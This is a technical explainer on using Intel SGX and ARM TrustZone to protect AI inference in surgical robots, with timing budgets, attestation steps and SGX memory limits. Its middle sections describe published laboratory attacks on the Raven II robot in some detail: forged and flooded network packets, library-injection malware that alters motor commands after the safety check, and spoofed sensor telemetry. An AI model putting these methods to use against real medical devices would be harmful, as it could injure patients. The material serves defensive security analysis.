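# Trusted execution environments for AI inference in medical robots: ARM TrustZone, Intel SGX and their limits

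## Trusted execution environments and the computers inside a medical robot

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that holds code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. The two best-known designs are Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and ARM's TrustZone. SGX puts protected regions called enclaves inside ordinary programs, while TrustZone splits a processor into a normal world for the main operating system and a secure world for protected code.

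Medical robots are candidates for trusted execution environments because they now run neural networks, which interpret the surgeon's camera picture and, in research systems, steer the instruments. Inference, which means running a trained network on new data, has to be fast, so it is done close to the patient. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are therefore stored on a machine that the manufacturer has sold and no longer controls.

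### The robot's computers

A typical surgical robot divides its computing among a surgeon's console, a control computer and small controllers at the joints. If it runs neural networks, it also needs a vision computer, or at least an accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU) in the control computer. Commercial makers publish few details, so the best-known layouts come from research robots.

The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) combines open electronics and software with arms and consoles largely from retired da Vinci surgical robots, made by the American company Intuitive. In *Software Architecture of the da Vinci Research Kit*, Chen, Deguet and colleagues describe a design in which one Linux PC does all the control computing. Boards near the arms read the sensors and drive the motors. For safety, their hardware also checks motor current and runs a watchdog timer that trips if the PC stops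 communicating. A complete da Vinci needs 13 sets of these boards. On the PC, a low-level loop corrects the joints 3,000 times a second (3 kHz), and a higher-level loop calculates the arm's geometry at 1 kHz. The Raven II, another research robot, also runs its control loop at 1 kHz.

*ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer three-arm robot that a laboratory can assemble from purchasable parts for about $137,000. Again, one Linux computer, mounted on the cart beside the patient, runs the control software. The point at which AI enters this system matters for security. A learned policy, which is a network trained to carry out part of a task, sends out a target position for the instrument's tip, just as the software that follows the surgeon's hands does. The computer then processes either target in the same way. It turns the target into joint speeds that keep the instrument pivoting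 about the incision, caps velocity and acceleration, and passes the result to the arm.

Commercial robots are moving towards heavier computing. Intuitive (2025) says its latest model, the da Vinci 5, has more than 10,000 times the computing power of the da Vinci Xi. *A surgeon and Intuitive exec explain what da Vinci 5’s 10,000x computing* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company developed the architecture with the chip maker NVIDIA. The algorithms it describes recognise the step of the operation and the anatomy in view, mainly so that surgeons can review the case afterwards.

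In both research robots, the surgeon's commands pass through a single Linux machine to reach the motors. An attacker with full control of that machine can alter any command.

### Time budgets

Whatever protection a designer adds has to fit into the time between one cycle and the next.

| Part of the robot | Rate | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| dVRK joint loop | 3 kHz | 0.33 ms |
| dVRK geometry loop, Raven II control loop | 1 kHz | 1 ms |
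| ARTS instrument arms | 500 Hz | 2 ms |
| ARTS endoscope arm | 125 Hz | 8 ms |
| ARTS cameras | 30 frames per second | 33 ms |

A millisecond is tight even without any security. Chen and colleagues timed messages sent between two programs on the same PC through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. A message took 0.24 ms on average and 2.1 ms at worst. When the receiving program checked for messages 1,000 times a second, the average rose to 0.79 ms, so a message and its reply would have taken about 1.6 ms. The team therefore kept the fast loops inside one program with shared memory, where a transfer took about 0.02 ms. A TEE adds another boundary of this sort, which a protected control loop would cross in every cycle.

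Vision tasks have more time to spare. The main ones are instrument tracking and tissue segmentation, which labels each pixel as, for example, liver, artery or instrument. The segmentation model in *ATLAS* (2026) takes between 3.8 and 13.2 ms per frame, depending on its size, on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. With a budget of 33 ms per frame, the largest version could take about 2.5 times as long before it dropped frames, and the smallest almost nine times as long.

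Other systems have no such spare time. The depth-estimation network in *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) takes 38.4 ms per frame on an A100, also a data-centre GPU, so it exceeds the time budget even without protection. In *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026), two networks that locate instruments and estimate depth together took about 34 ms. The developers cut the whole pipeline to 25.9 ms by estimating depth only on every fourth frame, reasoning that tissue moves more slowly than instruments.

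Frame rate and delay are separate limits, since a system can start on one frame before it has finished the last. *TransGHOST* (2026) describes a pipeline for eye surgery that fills in the view behind the instruments. Its median delay is 51.7 ms, of which segmentation takes 13.8 ms, and one frame in twenty takes longer than 85.5 ms. *TransGHOST* compares these figures with 100 ms, a delay that earlier studies reported as acceptable for surgical video. On ARTS, the endoscope picture takes 68 ms to reach the monitor, which would leave about 32 ms for any network in the display path.

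Motion assistance runs at two rates. A policy that relies on camera images receives a new one every 33 ms, while the arm's control loop runs every 2 ms and follows the latest target. The policy network can therefore run at the slower rate, provided the TEE contains only the network and not the control loop.

These timings probably make protected inference look more practical than it is, because they come from powerful GPUs. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in a paper discussed below, lists the lack of GPU support among the drawbacks of SGX-style enclaves. A network moved into such an enclave therefore loses GPU acceleration, in addition to any other overhead the enclave adds.

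### What a TEE provides

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's usual definition of a TEE. A TEE offers "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data inside it, and cannot alter the code. These parties may include the operating system, its administrators and the owner of the hardware.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for this protection to hold. On an ordinary PC, that includes the whole operating system. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that an enclave reduces it to the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave. With TrustZone, the trusted computing base also includes the secure world's operating system. ANSSI adds that developers often lose the benefit of a smaller base by putting entire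 applications into an enclave. It is tempting to do this with a neural-network library and all its dependencies.

Four services matter to a robot maker. Isolation keeps other software out of protected memory. SGX encrypts that memory and decrypts it only inside the processor, while TrustZone blocks access from the normal world but, in its basic form, leaves the memory unencrypted. In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next, so the secure world starts from code the manufacturer approved. SGX relies less on the boot sequence because the processor takes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each enclave as it loads.

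Attestation lets a remote party check which code is running in the TEE by verifying a statement signed by the hardware. SGX provides attestation but TrustZone does not, which is why ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis. Sealing encrypts stored data so that only the same protected code on the same device can decrypt it. *Centralized Duplicate Removal Video Storage System with Privacy Preservation in IoT* explains that an SGX processor derives the sealing key from a root key in its hardware, and that a different enclave, or the same enclave on a different chip, gets a different key.

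### One model's path to the robot

Suppose a manufacturer has trained a better segmentation network and wants to send it to robots already in hospitals. With SGX-style hardware, the steps would be as follows.

1. The manufacturer's server encrypts the weights and sends the file. The hospital network and the robot's ordinary disk can carry it safely, since nobody there has the key.
2. The robot starts and loads the protected program. The program holds no secrets yet. As *Secure and Efficient Regression Analysis Using a Hybrid Cryptographic Framework* explains for SGX, secrets arrive only after the enclave is in place.
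3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash of the program and a key for an encrypted connection to it.
4. The server traces the signature back to the processor's maker and compares the hash with that of the program it released. If both are right, it sends the model key over the encrypted connection.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory. It also seals the model key to disk, so that the robot can start next time without a network.
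6. A camera frame comes in through the ordinary operating system. The program copies it into protected memory, runs the network and hands back the result.

A robot that uses TrustZone would need a different way to do steps 3 and 4. The manufacturer could build its own attestation and release the model key after a successful check, or it could bind the key to each machine at the factory. ANSSI describes both methods and expects the first to be more common in the cloud. Binding seems more attractive in an operating theatre, where a robot has to start even when the internet connection is down.

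A sealed file shows that the right program wrote it, but not that it is the newest version, so an attacker might restore an older version along with its faults. The Consortium treats these rollback attacks as a grey area, with protection varying between chips.

Step 6 is the more serious one for a robot. The picture enters and the result leaves through ordinary software. If the result is a target for the instrument's tip, as on ARTS, malware in the operating system can change the target after it leaves the TEE. A TEE can therefore hide a network's weights while doing little to protect the motion that the network commands. Protecting that motion requires securing the camera input and the control path too. Buchner, Kinkelin and Rezabek note in *Survey on Trusted Execution Environments* that TrustZone can assign devices to the secure world, whereas SGX has no support for trusted peripherals.

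### Assets and attackers

The model's weights, the patient's images and the outputs that move the robot need different kinds of protection. Weights and images mostly need confidentiality, because a competitor could copy the weights and the images are medical records. Weights also need integrity, because a model with altered weights could mislabel tissue. The outputs need integrity and availability, meaning they must be correct and arrive in time, but they hardly need to be secret.

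Designers build TEEs to protect confidentiality and integrity. The Consortium states that current hardware TEEs do not address availability attacks as part of their threat model. With SGX, the untrusted operating system still allocates processor time and memory and handles interrupts, so it can stop an enclave by not running it. A cloud customer would lose a computing job, but on a robot an arm stops receiving targets in the middle of an operation, and the safe response has to come from outside the TEE. The dVRK has watchdog timers for this, and ARTS has a wired stop button that freezes all three arms while keeping their motors powered so that the arms do not sag.

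A TEE also does not check whether an input has been altered to make the network err, so a protected network will still process a doctored image and return the wrong answer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers dealt with these altered inputs, known as adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers concerned model theft.

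TEEs are best suited to defending against malware with operating-system privileges. On an unprotected robot, such malware can copy the weights, save the images and rewrite the commands. Isolation stops it from copying weights and images that stay inside the TEE, but it can still learn about them through side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, cache use, power or radio emission, that reveals protected data. In the Consortium's example from cryptography, a program processes a secret number bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. Anyone who can measure the processor's power use can read the number from the trace, and the total running time alone reveals the share of 1s. The programmer can close both leaks by adding a dummy operation for every 0. Neural networks also leak through side channels. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack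 on edge devices that used a shared cache to learn a model's architecture and input image size, which made extracting the model up to 5.8 times more effective than a blind attempt.

A network attacker starts further away and tries to intercept or forge traffic, as researchers have done with the Raven II. Hospital robots have many connections to attack. Buntz describes a surgeon at a California airport gate using da Vinci 5's telepresence link to talk a colleague in Texas through an operation. In Surgical Robotics Technology's *Cybersecurity for Surgical Robots*, Axel Wirth and Vidya Murthy of the security company MedCrypt add the manufacturers' remote support networks, and note that the US regulator regularly advises assuming that a hospital network is hostile. Ordinary encryption and authentication provide most of the protection against this attacker. A TEE helps by keeping the keys where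 malware on the robot cannot reach them.

Insiders and service technicians are harder to defend against because their access is legitimate. A technician may hold administrator rights, install software and restart the machine at will. ANSSI judges current TEEs too weak to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Its assessment concerns cloud servers, but a technician with administrator rights has much the same powers over a robot and can also open it to reach the hardware.

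The last attacker is the owner with physical access, which in practice means the hospital. The manufacturer worries about losing control of a machine that stands for years in someone else's building. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) describes the general problem that users with full access to a device's hardware and software can copy a proprietary model and pass it on. A rival could also buy a used robot and would not need the hospital's help. The dVRK exists partly because hospitals retire their da Vincis, and the parts list for ARTS gives second-hand prices for its clinical equipment. However, Wirth and Murthy observe that researchers cannot easily buy a surgical robot on eBay, and there seems to be no documented case of a hospital copying a robot's network, so the argument for this threat rests on reasoning about devices in general.

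Sources disagree about how well a TEE protects against an attacker who opens the case. The Consortium considers simple physical attacks in scope, including eavesdropping on the memory bus and extracting data from chilled memory chips. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. A robot maker would be wise to assume only the narrower protection that the vendors promise, since the vendors design the chips and issue the fixes.

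### Whether any medical robot does this

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no medical robot that runs its AI inside a TEE. But manufacturers rarely publish their security designs, so a commercial robot may well use one without this being publicly known.

Two papers come close to describing a medical robot that protects its AI inference with a TEE. *Fortifying AI-Driven Medical Robotics* (Anne, 2025) recommends TrustZone and SGX for this purpose, and its author works at Johnson & Johnson's medical technology business, but it is a literature review and does not describe a working robot. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) combines a TEE with software that checks a program's behaviour as it runs. It mentions ongoing work to apply the combination in robotics but does not indicate that the robots are medical. The closest published medical device is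 an ultrasound system that runs its inference inside SGX.

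## The attacks on the Raven II surgical robot

The best-documented attacks on a surgical robot are laboratory experiments on the Raven II, a two-armed research machine developed at the University of Washington. About 15 institutions were using it by 2015. That year a group at the same university attacked the network link between the surgeon's console and the robot. In 2016 a group at the University of Illinois put malware on the robot's control computer. Neither experiment involved a neural network or a TEE, but the output of a neural network running in a TEE would have to take much the same route to the motors as the surgeon's commands.

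The Raven II's console sends small changes in position over the network. Software on a Linux PC works out where the instrument's tip should go, converts this into joint positions, and calculates a torque for each motor. It checks the motor commands against fixed limits and writes them to two USB circuit boards, which pass them to the motors. The same boards send back readings of the motors' positions.

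### The link between console and robot

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, connected the console and the robot through a network hub and attached a third computer as the attacker. They focused on the traffic between the console and the robot because they thought hospitals would monitor physical access to both, making a compromise of either one less likely. Their 20 participants, who were engineering and computer science students, did a simplified surgical training exercise that involved moving three rubber blocks across a pegboard.

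The team sorted attacks into three classes by their effect on the surgeon. In "intention modification", the attacker changes, delays or drops the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In "intention manipulation", the attacker falsifies feedback, such as the video, so that the surgeon harms the patient with a movement that looked correct. The team did not test this class separately. In "hijacking", the robot ignores the surgeon and follows the attacker.

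Three participants finished the task in 33 to 65 seconds without delay, but took 72 to 745 seconds with random delays of up to 700 ms. Lost packets made the arms jerky. Grasping became difficult when the attacker dropped 55% of packets, and at 90% the robot was almost unusable.

Participants coped better with altered commands. When the attacker completely inverted the arms' movements, participants adjusted within about 1.5 seconds, and all five people in this test finished the task. Random mixtures of changes caused more problems, including dropped blocks and arms that left the permitted workspace. However, the participants were students moving rubber blocks, and 1.5 seconds of wrong movement inside a patient could cause serious harm.

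Attackers could hijack the robot because it accepted packets from any sender and used their sequence numbers to decide which were current. A forged packet with a higher number made the surgeon's packets look out of date, so the robot ignored them.

The attacker could also abuse the emergency stop. The Raven II halts when a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden region. One forged packet requesting such a movement stopped the robot, and the attacker could prevent anyone from restarting it by sending such packets repeatedly.

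Encryption and authentication would block the forged packets. Bonaci and colleagues measured some of the overhead by encrypting the traffic with AES, a standard cipher, on an intermediate PC with a 2.5 GHz quad-core processor. Processor use did not rise noticeably, and memory use rose by about 3,000 KB regardless of key length. They gave no figure for added delay, which matters more to a robot with a 1 ms control cycle. They recommended authenticating every packet as a minimum. They also doubted that a robot could encrypt its whole video feed in real time, but that doubt looks dated now that ordinary video-call software encrypts its streams.

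Authentication does not help when the attacker floods the connection. Bonaci, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems*, sent false packets to both ends of the link while six students moved plastic cylinders from wells to pegs. Under the heaviest flood, an index of the operators' performance fell from 9.2 to 0.9 bits per second. This drop probably overstates the damage, because the index comes from the slope of a line through only four levels of difficulty, and average movement times rose by between 32% and 65%. However, the researchers had limited the flood so that the robot remained usable.

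At the time, the da Vinci's surgeon sat in the same operating theatre as the patient and used a private connection. Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that medical technology companies are now preparing for operations across hundreds of miles. In October 2026 a surgeon performed an investigational prostate operation from 35 miles away, according to EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away*.

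### Malware on the control computer

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, considers a case that the Washington group had set aside, in which an attacker has already entered the hospital network and reached the robot's control PC. The attacker might have entered the network with a stolen password or through an unpatched device. The attack requires no source code and only an ordinary user's rights on the PC.

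The malware used a Linux feature that loads a substitute software library in place of a standard one, which let it sit between the control software and the USB boards. At first it only recorded the traffic. From the recordings, the researchers worked out that one byte in each packet showed the robot's state, including whether the surgeon's foot pedal was down. The robot releases its brakes and can move its arms only when the pedal is down, so the malware could wait for that moment before changing a motor command.

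The Raven II's software checks each motor command just before sending it. The malware changed the command after this check, and the USB boards did not verify what they received. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The malware raised the average time to write a command from 1.3 to 3.6 microseconds, too little to disturb the robot's timing in a 1,000-microsecond cycle.

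The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot then went into an emergency stop. In a few cases the jump broke the cables that drive the arms. The malware could also keep the robot out of use by reloading at every start. Accidental faults have caused similar jumps that tore patients' tissue, according to incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, so a hospital might mistake an attack for a malfunction.

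The control loop corrected small errors in the motor commands unless they lasted longer than about 64 ms. Larger errors could do damage sooner.

### A defence that predicts the movement

The robot's own check tested only the size of a command. Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that estimates a command's effect on the arm. They wanted it to catch any command that would move the instrument's tip by more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 ms, a limit they based on advice from surgeons.

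The detector uses equations for the motors and the arm to predict the next positions and speeds. It models only the three of the seven joints that do most to position the tip, and each prediction takes about 0.011 ms. The researchers set its thresholds from 600 fault-free runs of the model. To reduce false alarms, it reacts only when motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all look abnormal. The robot can then hold a previous safe position or stop.

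| Attack | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered surgeon's inputs | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Altered surgeon's inputs | Raven II's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Altered motor torques | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Altered motor torques | Raven II's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

These rates come from 1,925 simulations with altered inputs and 1,361 with altered torques. The model detected more attacks than the existing checks, which often reacted only after the arm had jumped. But its false alarms are a serious drawback if each one stops an operation. The simulations were of attacks, so the false alarm rate in ordinary surgery could be quite different.

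### False images and false telemetry

False information can also make a robot go wrong. *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on experimental force-feedback software for the Raven II. The software uses a depth camera to calculate when an instrument touches a surface, then makes the surgeon's hand control resist. The original version of ROS let any program on the network take over another program's name, so malware could replace the camera's messages with its own.

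Chung and colleagues used only a simulator to avoid damaging the robot. When they erased 90% of the pixels in the depth map, a deliberately extreme case, the simulated instrument passed through the surface it should have stopped at. They acknowledge that later safety checks might catch such an attack, because the false data enter at the start of the process.

ROS 2, the newer version, can authenticate and encrypt messages. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) attacked a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot but not a surgical one, with these security features turned on. Their attack changed messages before ROS 2 protected them, using the same Linux feature as the 2016 malware. The receiving program therefore got false data with valid authentication.

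The attack replaced the control signals from the robot's policy model with the attacker's own. At the same time, it replaced the robot's telemetry (its reports about itself) with data from a simulated arm doing the intended task. The policy model also received the simulated data, so its later outputs fitted the simulation and not the real arm. In all 100 trials with the security features on, the real arm carried out unauthorised actions while the monitoring screen showed normal work. Four statistical detectors missed the false telemetry in 87% to 100% of attempts.

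The attacker needed no administrator rights, only a way to get the code onto the machine. Shen and colleagues suggest that a robot's developers might install it along with third-party software. On Docker, a platform for sharing software, they counted about 4,400 ready-made ROS packages from outside the main publishers, with 7.6 million downloads in total. They did not find that any of these were malicious.

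The attack is less of a threat to a surgeon-operated robot. The researchers forged still images of the finished task and assumed that the monitor had no independent sensor. A surgeon watching live endoscope video would be harder to deceive, and the researchers consider forging several live video feeds impractical. The attack also delayed messages by up to 3 ms, which is easy to hide when messages are 33 ms apart but would disrupt a 1 ms control loop.

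### What a TEE would have changed

A TEE that contained only a neural network would not have stopped any of these attacks. The table shows what a TEE that contained more than that could have done.

| Attack | Property broken | Would isolation have stopped it? | What else would have to be inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or forged commands on the link (Bonaci and colleagues) | Integrity | Not by itself; authentication would | The keys and the code that checks packets, at both ends |
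| Emergency stop by forged packet (Bonaci and colleagues) | Availability | Not by itself; authentication would | The same keys and code |
| Delayed, dropped or flooding packets (Bonaci and colleagues) | Availability | No | Nothing would help; the network needs its own defences |
| Motor commands altered after the safety check (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | Integrity | Yes, if it extended to the motor boards | The control software, the safety check and the USB connection |
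| False depth images (Chung and colleagues) | Integrity of input | Only if it included the camera's data path | The camera connection, or a signing chip in the camera |
| Control signals and telemetry replaced before authentication (Shen and colleagues) | Integrity of input and output | Only if it extended to the sensors and motors | The code that creates and signs messages, and the sensor and motor connections |

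Confidentiality, which TEEs protect best, matters little in these attacks. The 2016 malware read the robot's state from unencrypted USB traffic, which helped time the attack, but the harm came from changing commands. An attacker could have changed them at a random moment and still had some chance of success.

Keeping the authentication keys in a TEE would add little protection by itself. Malware that could steal them from the control PC could also change the motor commands directly, so it would hardly need to forge packets.

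### From the network's output to the motors

On a robot built like the Raven II, even if a TEE protected the neural network, ordinary software would still have to convert the network's target into joint positions and torques. Alemzadeh and colleagues list attacks on several of these steps. In one, malware adds a small drift to the results of the sine and cosine functions, which makes the geometry calculation fail and puts the robot into an unwanted state. During this attack, the TEE would still work correctly, and attestation would still show the right code inside it.

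The TEE could sign the target, but this helps only if the software that receives it is also protected. That software converts the target into motor torques, which the signature doesn't cover. If it runs in the normal operating system, malware can alter the torques after the software has checked the signature.

Shen and colleagues propose placing a secure microcontroller or TEE at each sensor to sign every reading together with a counter, so that malware could not forge a reading or replay an old one. This design, which they did not build, would expose false telemetry but would not by itself stop an attacker's commands from reaching the motors.

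A designer could instead move the whole control path into the TEE, but that would require protected device connections and guaranteed processor time, and would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base.

The other option is to leave the control software outside the trusted execution environment and check its commands next to the motors. Alemzadeh and colleagues favoured checking there because an attacker would then have to compromise the hardware controllers, which are harder to reach. The Raven II's USB boards have only an 8-bit microcontroller with 128 KB of flash memory, which might be too weak to run the predictive model, so the researchers suggested a custom trusted hardware module. For preventing sudden, dangerous movements, checking commands at the motors seems a better use of protected hardware than isolating the network, because it works whichever upstream program has failed.

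Such a check has trouble detecting changes that look like normal movement. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added artificial attacks to recordings from a real Raven II. They point out that the 2016 detector reads commands, so it cannot detect false joint positions on their way back from the robot. They also measured how far the tip had to stray before different checks could reliably distinguish an attack from normal operation, taking 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable error.

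One of their checks compares the joint positions that the software requested with those the robot reported. It detected altered torques at 0.53 mm, because the arm moved away from its requested position. It missed altered targets up to 2.85 mm, because the arm followed the false target accurately and left little difference to detect. A network's output could be altered in the same way after it leaves the TEE.

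Even these distances are optimistic, because they assume no limit on false alarms. A monitor that checks the robot's data every 227 ms makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce roughly 160 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect false joint readings. The network could distinguish a sudden error of 0.14 mm from normal data, but they found no workable alarm threshold once they limited false alarms.

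During teleoperation, the surgeon can see an arm move to the wrong place and react. Zhang and colleagues note that an autonomous robot lacks this safeguard. Its controller may also respond to false joint readings by moving the robot to correct an error that does not exist.

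## An ultrasound system that runs its AI inside Intel SGX

Demetics Medical Technology, a Chinese company that makes AI software for ultrasound, used SGX to stop anyone from copying its neural networks, whereas the Raven II experiments were about changing a robot's commands. Its products are diagnostic devices, not robots, and help doctors interpret scans, for example by finding thyroid nodules.

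The public account is an announcement by Intel, which supplied the technology and had an interest in promoting it. Medical AI companies often have to install their software on the customer's premises, so Demetics faced the same problem as a robot maker whose networks are installed on hospital machines. Demetics put its algorithms in SGX enclaves. The project team also optimised the network's core calculation, matrix multiplication, by hand with the help of Intel's C++ compiler.

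Intel reports that more than 400 Chinese hospitals had Demetics products, but not how many of those products used SGX. It also reports that nodule detection became 30% to 40% more accurate, but this figure comes from Demetics's internal tests comparing the company's deep-learning framework with an open-source one, and doesn't measure the effect of SGX. Intel doesn't give the processing time per image, the size of the neural network or enclave, or the processor model, and it doesn't compare the system with the same network running outside an enclave. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the system would be fast enough for live surgical video.

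### How an enclave works

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, illustrates the original version of SGX with a similar example, a service that processes confidential medical images. The enclave holds the code that decrypts each image, processes it and encrypts the result. The code that receives and stores the encrypted images stays outside.

SGX reserves part of the computer's main memory for enclaves and divides it into 4 KB pages. The processor tracks which enclave owns each page and blocks access by other software and by devices that read memory directly.

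The untrusted operating system builds the enclave. One processor instruction starts the build, and another copies in each page of code and data. The processor hashes the contents as they load, and a final instruction completes the hash and ends loading. If malware changes the program before or during loading, the hash changes too. The operating system can read everything it loads, so the network's weights have to arrive after loading ends.

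An ordinary program uses a special instruction to enter the enclave and run its code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it can enter only at a fixed set of points, so malware cannot jump into the middle of the code to skip a check. Another instruction returns control to the program.

The operating system has to handle interrupts, such as a camera's signal that a new frame is ready. Before handing over control, the processor saves the enclave's working values inside the enclave and replaces them with artificial ones, so the operating system cannot read a half-finished calculation.

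*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that access checks inside the processor keep enclaves apart from each other and from ordinary programs, while memory encryption protects the data outside the chip. The encryption does not separate one enclave from another, because all enclaves on a machine share one key.

If enclaves need more memory than SGX has reserved, the operating system moves some pages to ordinary memory, a process called paging. The processor encrypts each page before it leaves. When the page comes back, the processor decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it or substituted an older copy. These steps keep paging safe but make it slow.

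Remote attestation depends on a chain of keys that leads back to Intel. On a machine with a single processor, the chip contains a root key, and Intel keeps a copy. Intel derives a second key from it and publishes a certificate for that second key. On the machine, one dedicated enclave creates the key that signs attestation reports, and another uses the second key to certify it. Cloud companies can download the certificates in bulk so that their servers don't need to contact Intel while running. A robot maker could probably do the same, which would help in hospitals with restricted networks.

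The original SGX gave Intel an even larger role. Costan and Devadas found that a computer's owner needed a third party, then Intel itself, to approve every enclave. They also concluded that a careful developer could not rely on SGX for secure remote computation because of gaps in its guarantees.

### Small memory with freshness, or large memory without it

Early SGX could detect tampering with the memory chips. It used an integrity tree, in which counters record changes to each block of memory, further counters protect those counters, and so on up to a small set stored inside the processor. An attacker who replaces a block with an old copy cannot also turn back the counters inside the processor, so the processor detects the replacement. This provides freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written.

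The tree limited how much memory an enclave could use. Johnson and colleagues at Intel explain that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight but makes the processor fetch more counters when it reads data. Going from 128 MB, the limit on some early chips, to 512 GB would have taken four more levels. The tree also uses memory.

Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Intel gives the new limit on protected memory as 512 GB for each third-generation Xeon Scalable processor, or 1 TB on a machine with two. Johnson and colleagues compare the protection SGX offers with and without the tree.

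| Protection of enclave memory | Early SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Against software: confidentiality, integrity and freshness | Yes | Yes |
| Against physical attack: confidentiality | Yes | Partly |
| Against physical attack: integrity | Yes | No |
| Against physical attack: freshness | Yes | No |

Server SGX needs other ways to stop malicious software. If two memory addresses led to the same physical location, for example, a program could get around the access checks. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and SGX uses one of them to mark each line that an enclave has written. Ordinary software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor shuts SGX down, which on a robot would stop the protected network until someone restarted the machine.

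The table entry is "partly" because the encryption protects against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once but not against one who watches it change. After researchers used physical attacks on the memory connection to extract keys, Intel (2025) confirmed that server SGX does not protect against such attacks. Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel (2026) describes as adding a short check code to each line of memory to expose altered data. The code does not appear to include a version counter, so an old line restored together with its old code would probably pass the check.

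Early SGX protected memory better than server SGX against someone who opens the robot's case, such as a hospital or a rival, but it had much less room for a neural network. A robot maker worried mainly about malware therefore loses little with server SGX.

### Fitting ResNet-50 into an early enclave

ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, has about 25.6 million weights. At four bytes each, the usual size during training, they take up 102 MB. Developers often shrink weights to one byte each for inference, which reduces the total to 26 MB, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

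In *InferONNX* (2025), Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis used a processor with 128 MB of enclave memory, of which about 100 MB was usable. ResNet-50's weights, at four bytes each, would exceed that on their own. Their software took up about 59 MB, leaving 41 MB for a model.

| Bytes per weight | ResNet-50 weights | Compared with 41 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 102 MB | 61 MB too large |
| 2 | 51 MB | 10 MB too large |
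| 1 | 26 MB | 15 MB to spare |

With this software, paging begins once the weights average more than about 1.6 bytes each, even if the network needs no working memory. It then recurs on every frame because the network uses all its weights each time. With four-byte weights, the processor would have to reload at least 61 MB per frame, or about 15,000 pages. At 30 frames per second, that leaves 2.2 microseconds per page, even if the network's calculations took no time.

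One-byte weights fit, but the network also has to store each layer's output while it runs. For ResNet-50's standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest output has about 800,000 values and takes up 0.8 MB at one byte each. A full high-definition picture has about 41 times as many pixels, so the same output would take up 33 MB, more than twice the remaining space. A surgical system would therefore have to shrink the picture or process it in pieces.

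### InferONNX's measurements

InferONNX is a research system for running neural networks in SGX enclaves with little memory. Common AI frameworks are far too large for this. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis put PyTorch at about 760 MB and TensorFlow at 1.3 GB, so they used Tract, a 46 MB inference engine. Tract runs on Occlum, a small operating-system layer that lets ordinary programs run inside an enclave.

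The system reads networks in ONNX, a standard file format, and carries out their operations one by one. Because the network is data rather than compiled code, it is harder for a malicious model supplier to slip a harmful program into the enclave. A manufacturer could also update a network without changing the enclave's hash. But attestation would identify the inference software and not the network it was running, so the manufacturer would need to check the model file separately.

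In normal use, InferONNX stores models encrypted on disk. A client sends an image over an encrypted connection, and the enclave loads the right model, decrypts it, runs it and returns the result. To limit paging, the developers split each model into parts that run in sequence. They timed every operation inside and outside SGX and put the ones that slowed down most in their own parts. They grouped the rest, starting a new part whenever the current one would overflow the enclave's memory.

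The tests used eight image-recognition models on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-7700 processor and 32 GB of ordinary memory. The models included two larger versions of ResNet, but not ResNet-50. The times below are for the unprotected models, already loaded into memory.

| Model | File size | Parts needed to fit | Time without SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet1.0 | 4.8 MB | 3 | 34 ms |
| MobileNet V2 | 13.5 MB | 6 | 162 ms |
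| DenseNet121 | 31.2 MB | 31 | 381 ms |
| EfficientNet Lite4 | 49.5 MB | 36 | 511 ms |
| Inception V3 | 90.9 MB | 23 | 597 ms |
| ResNet101 V2 | 170 MB | 25 | 839 ms |
| ResNet152 V2 | 230 MB | 34 | 1,073 ms |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 | 1,257 ms |

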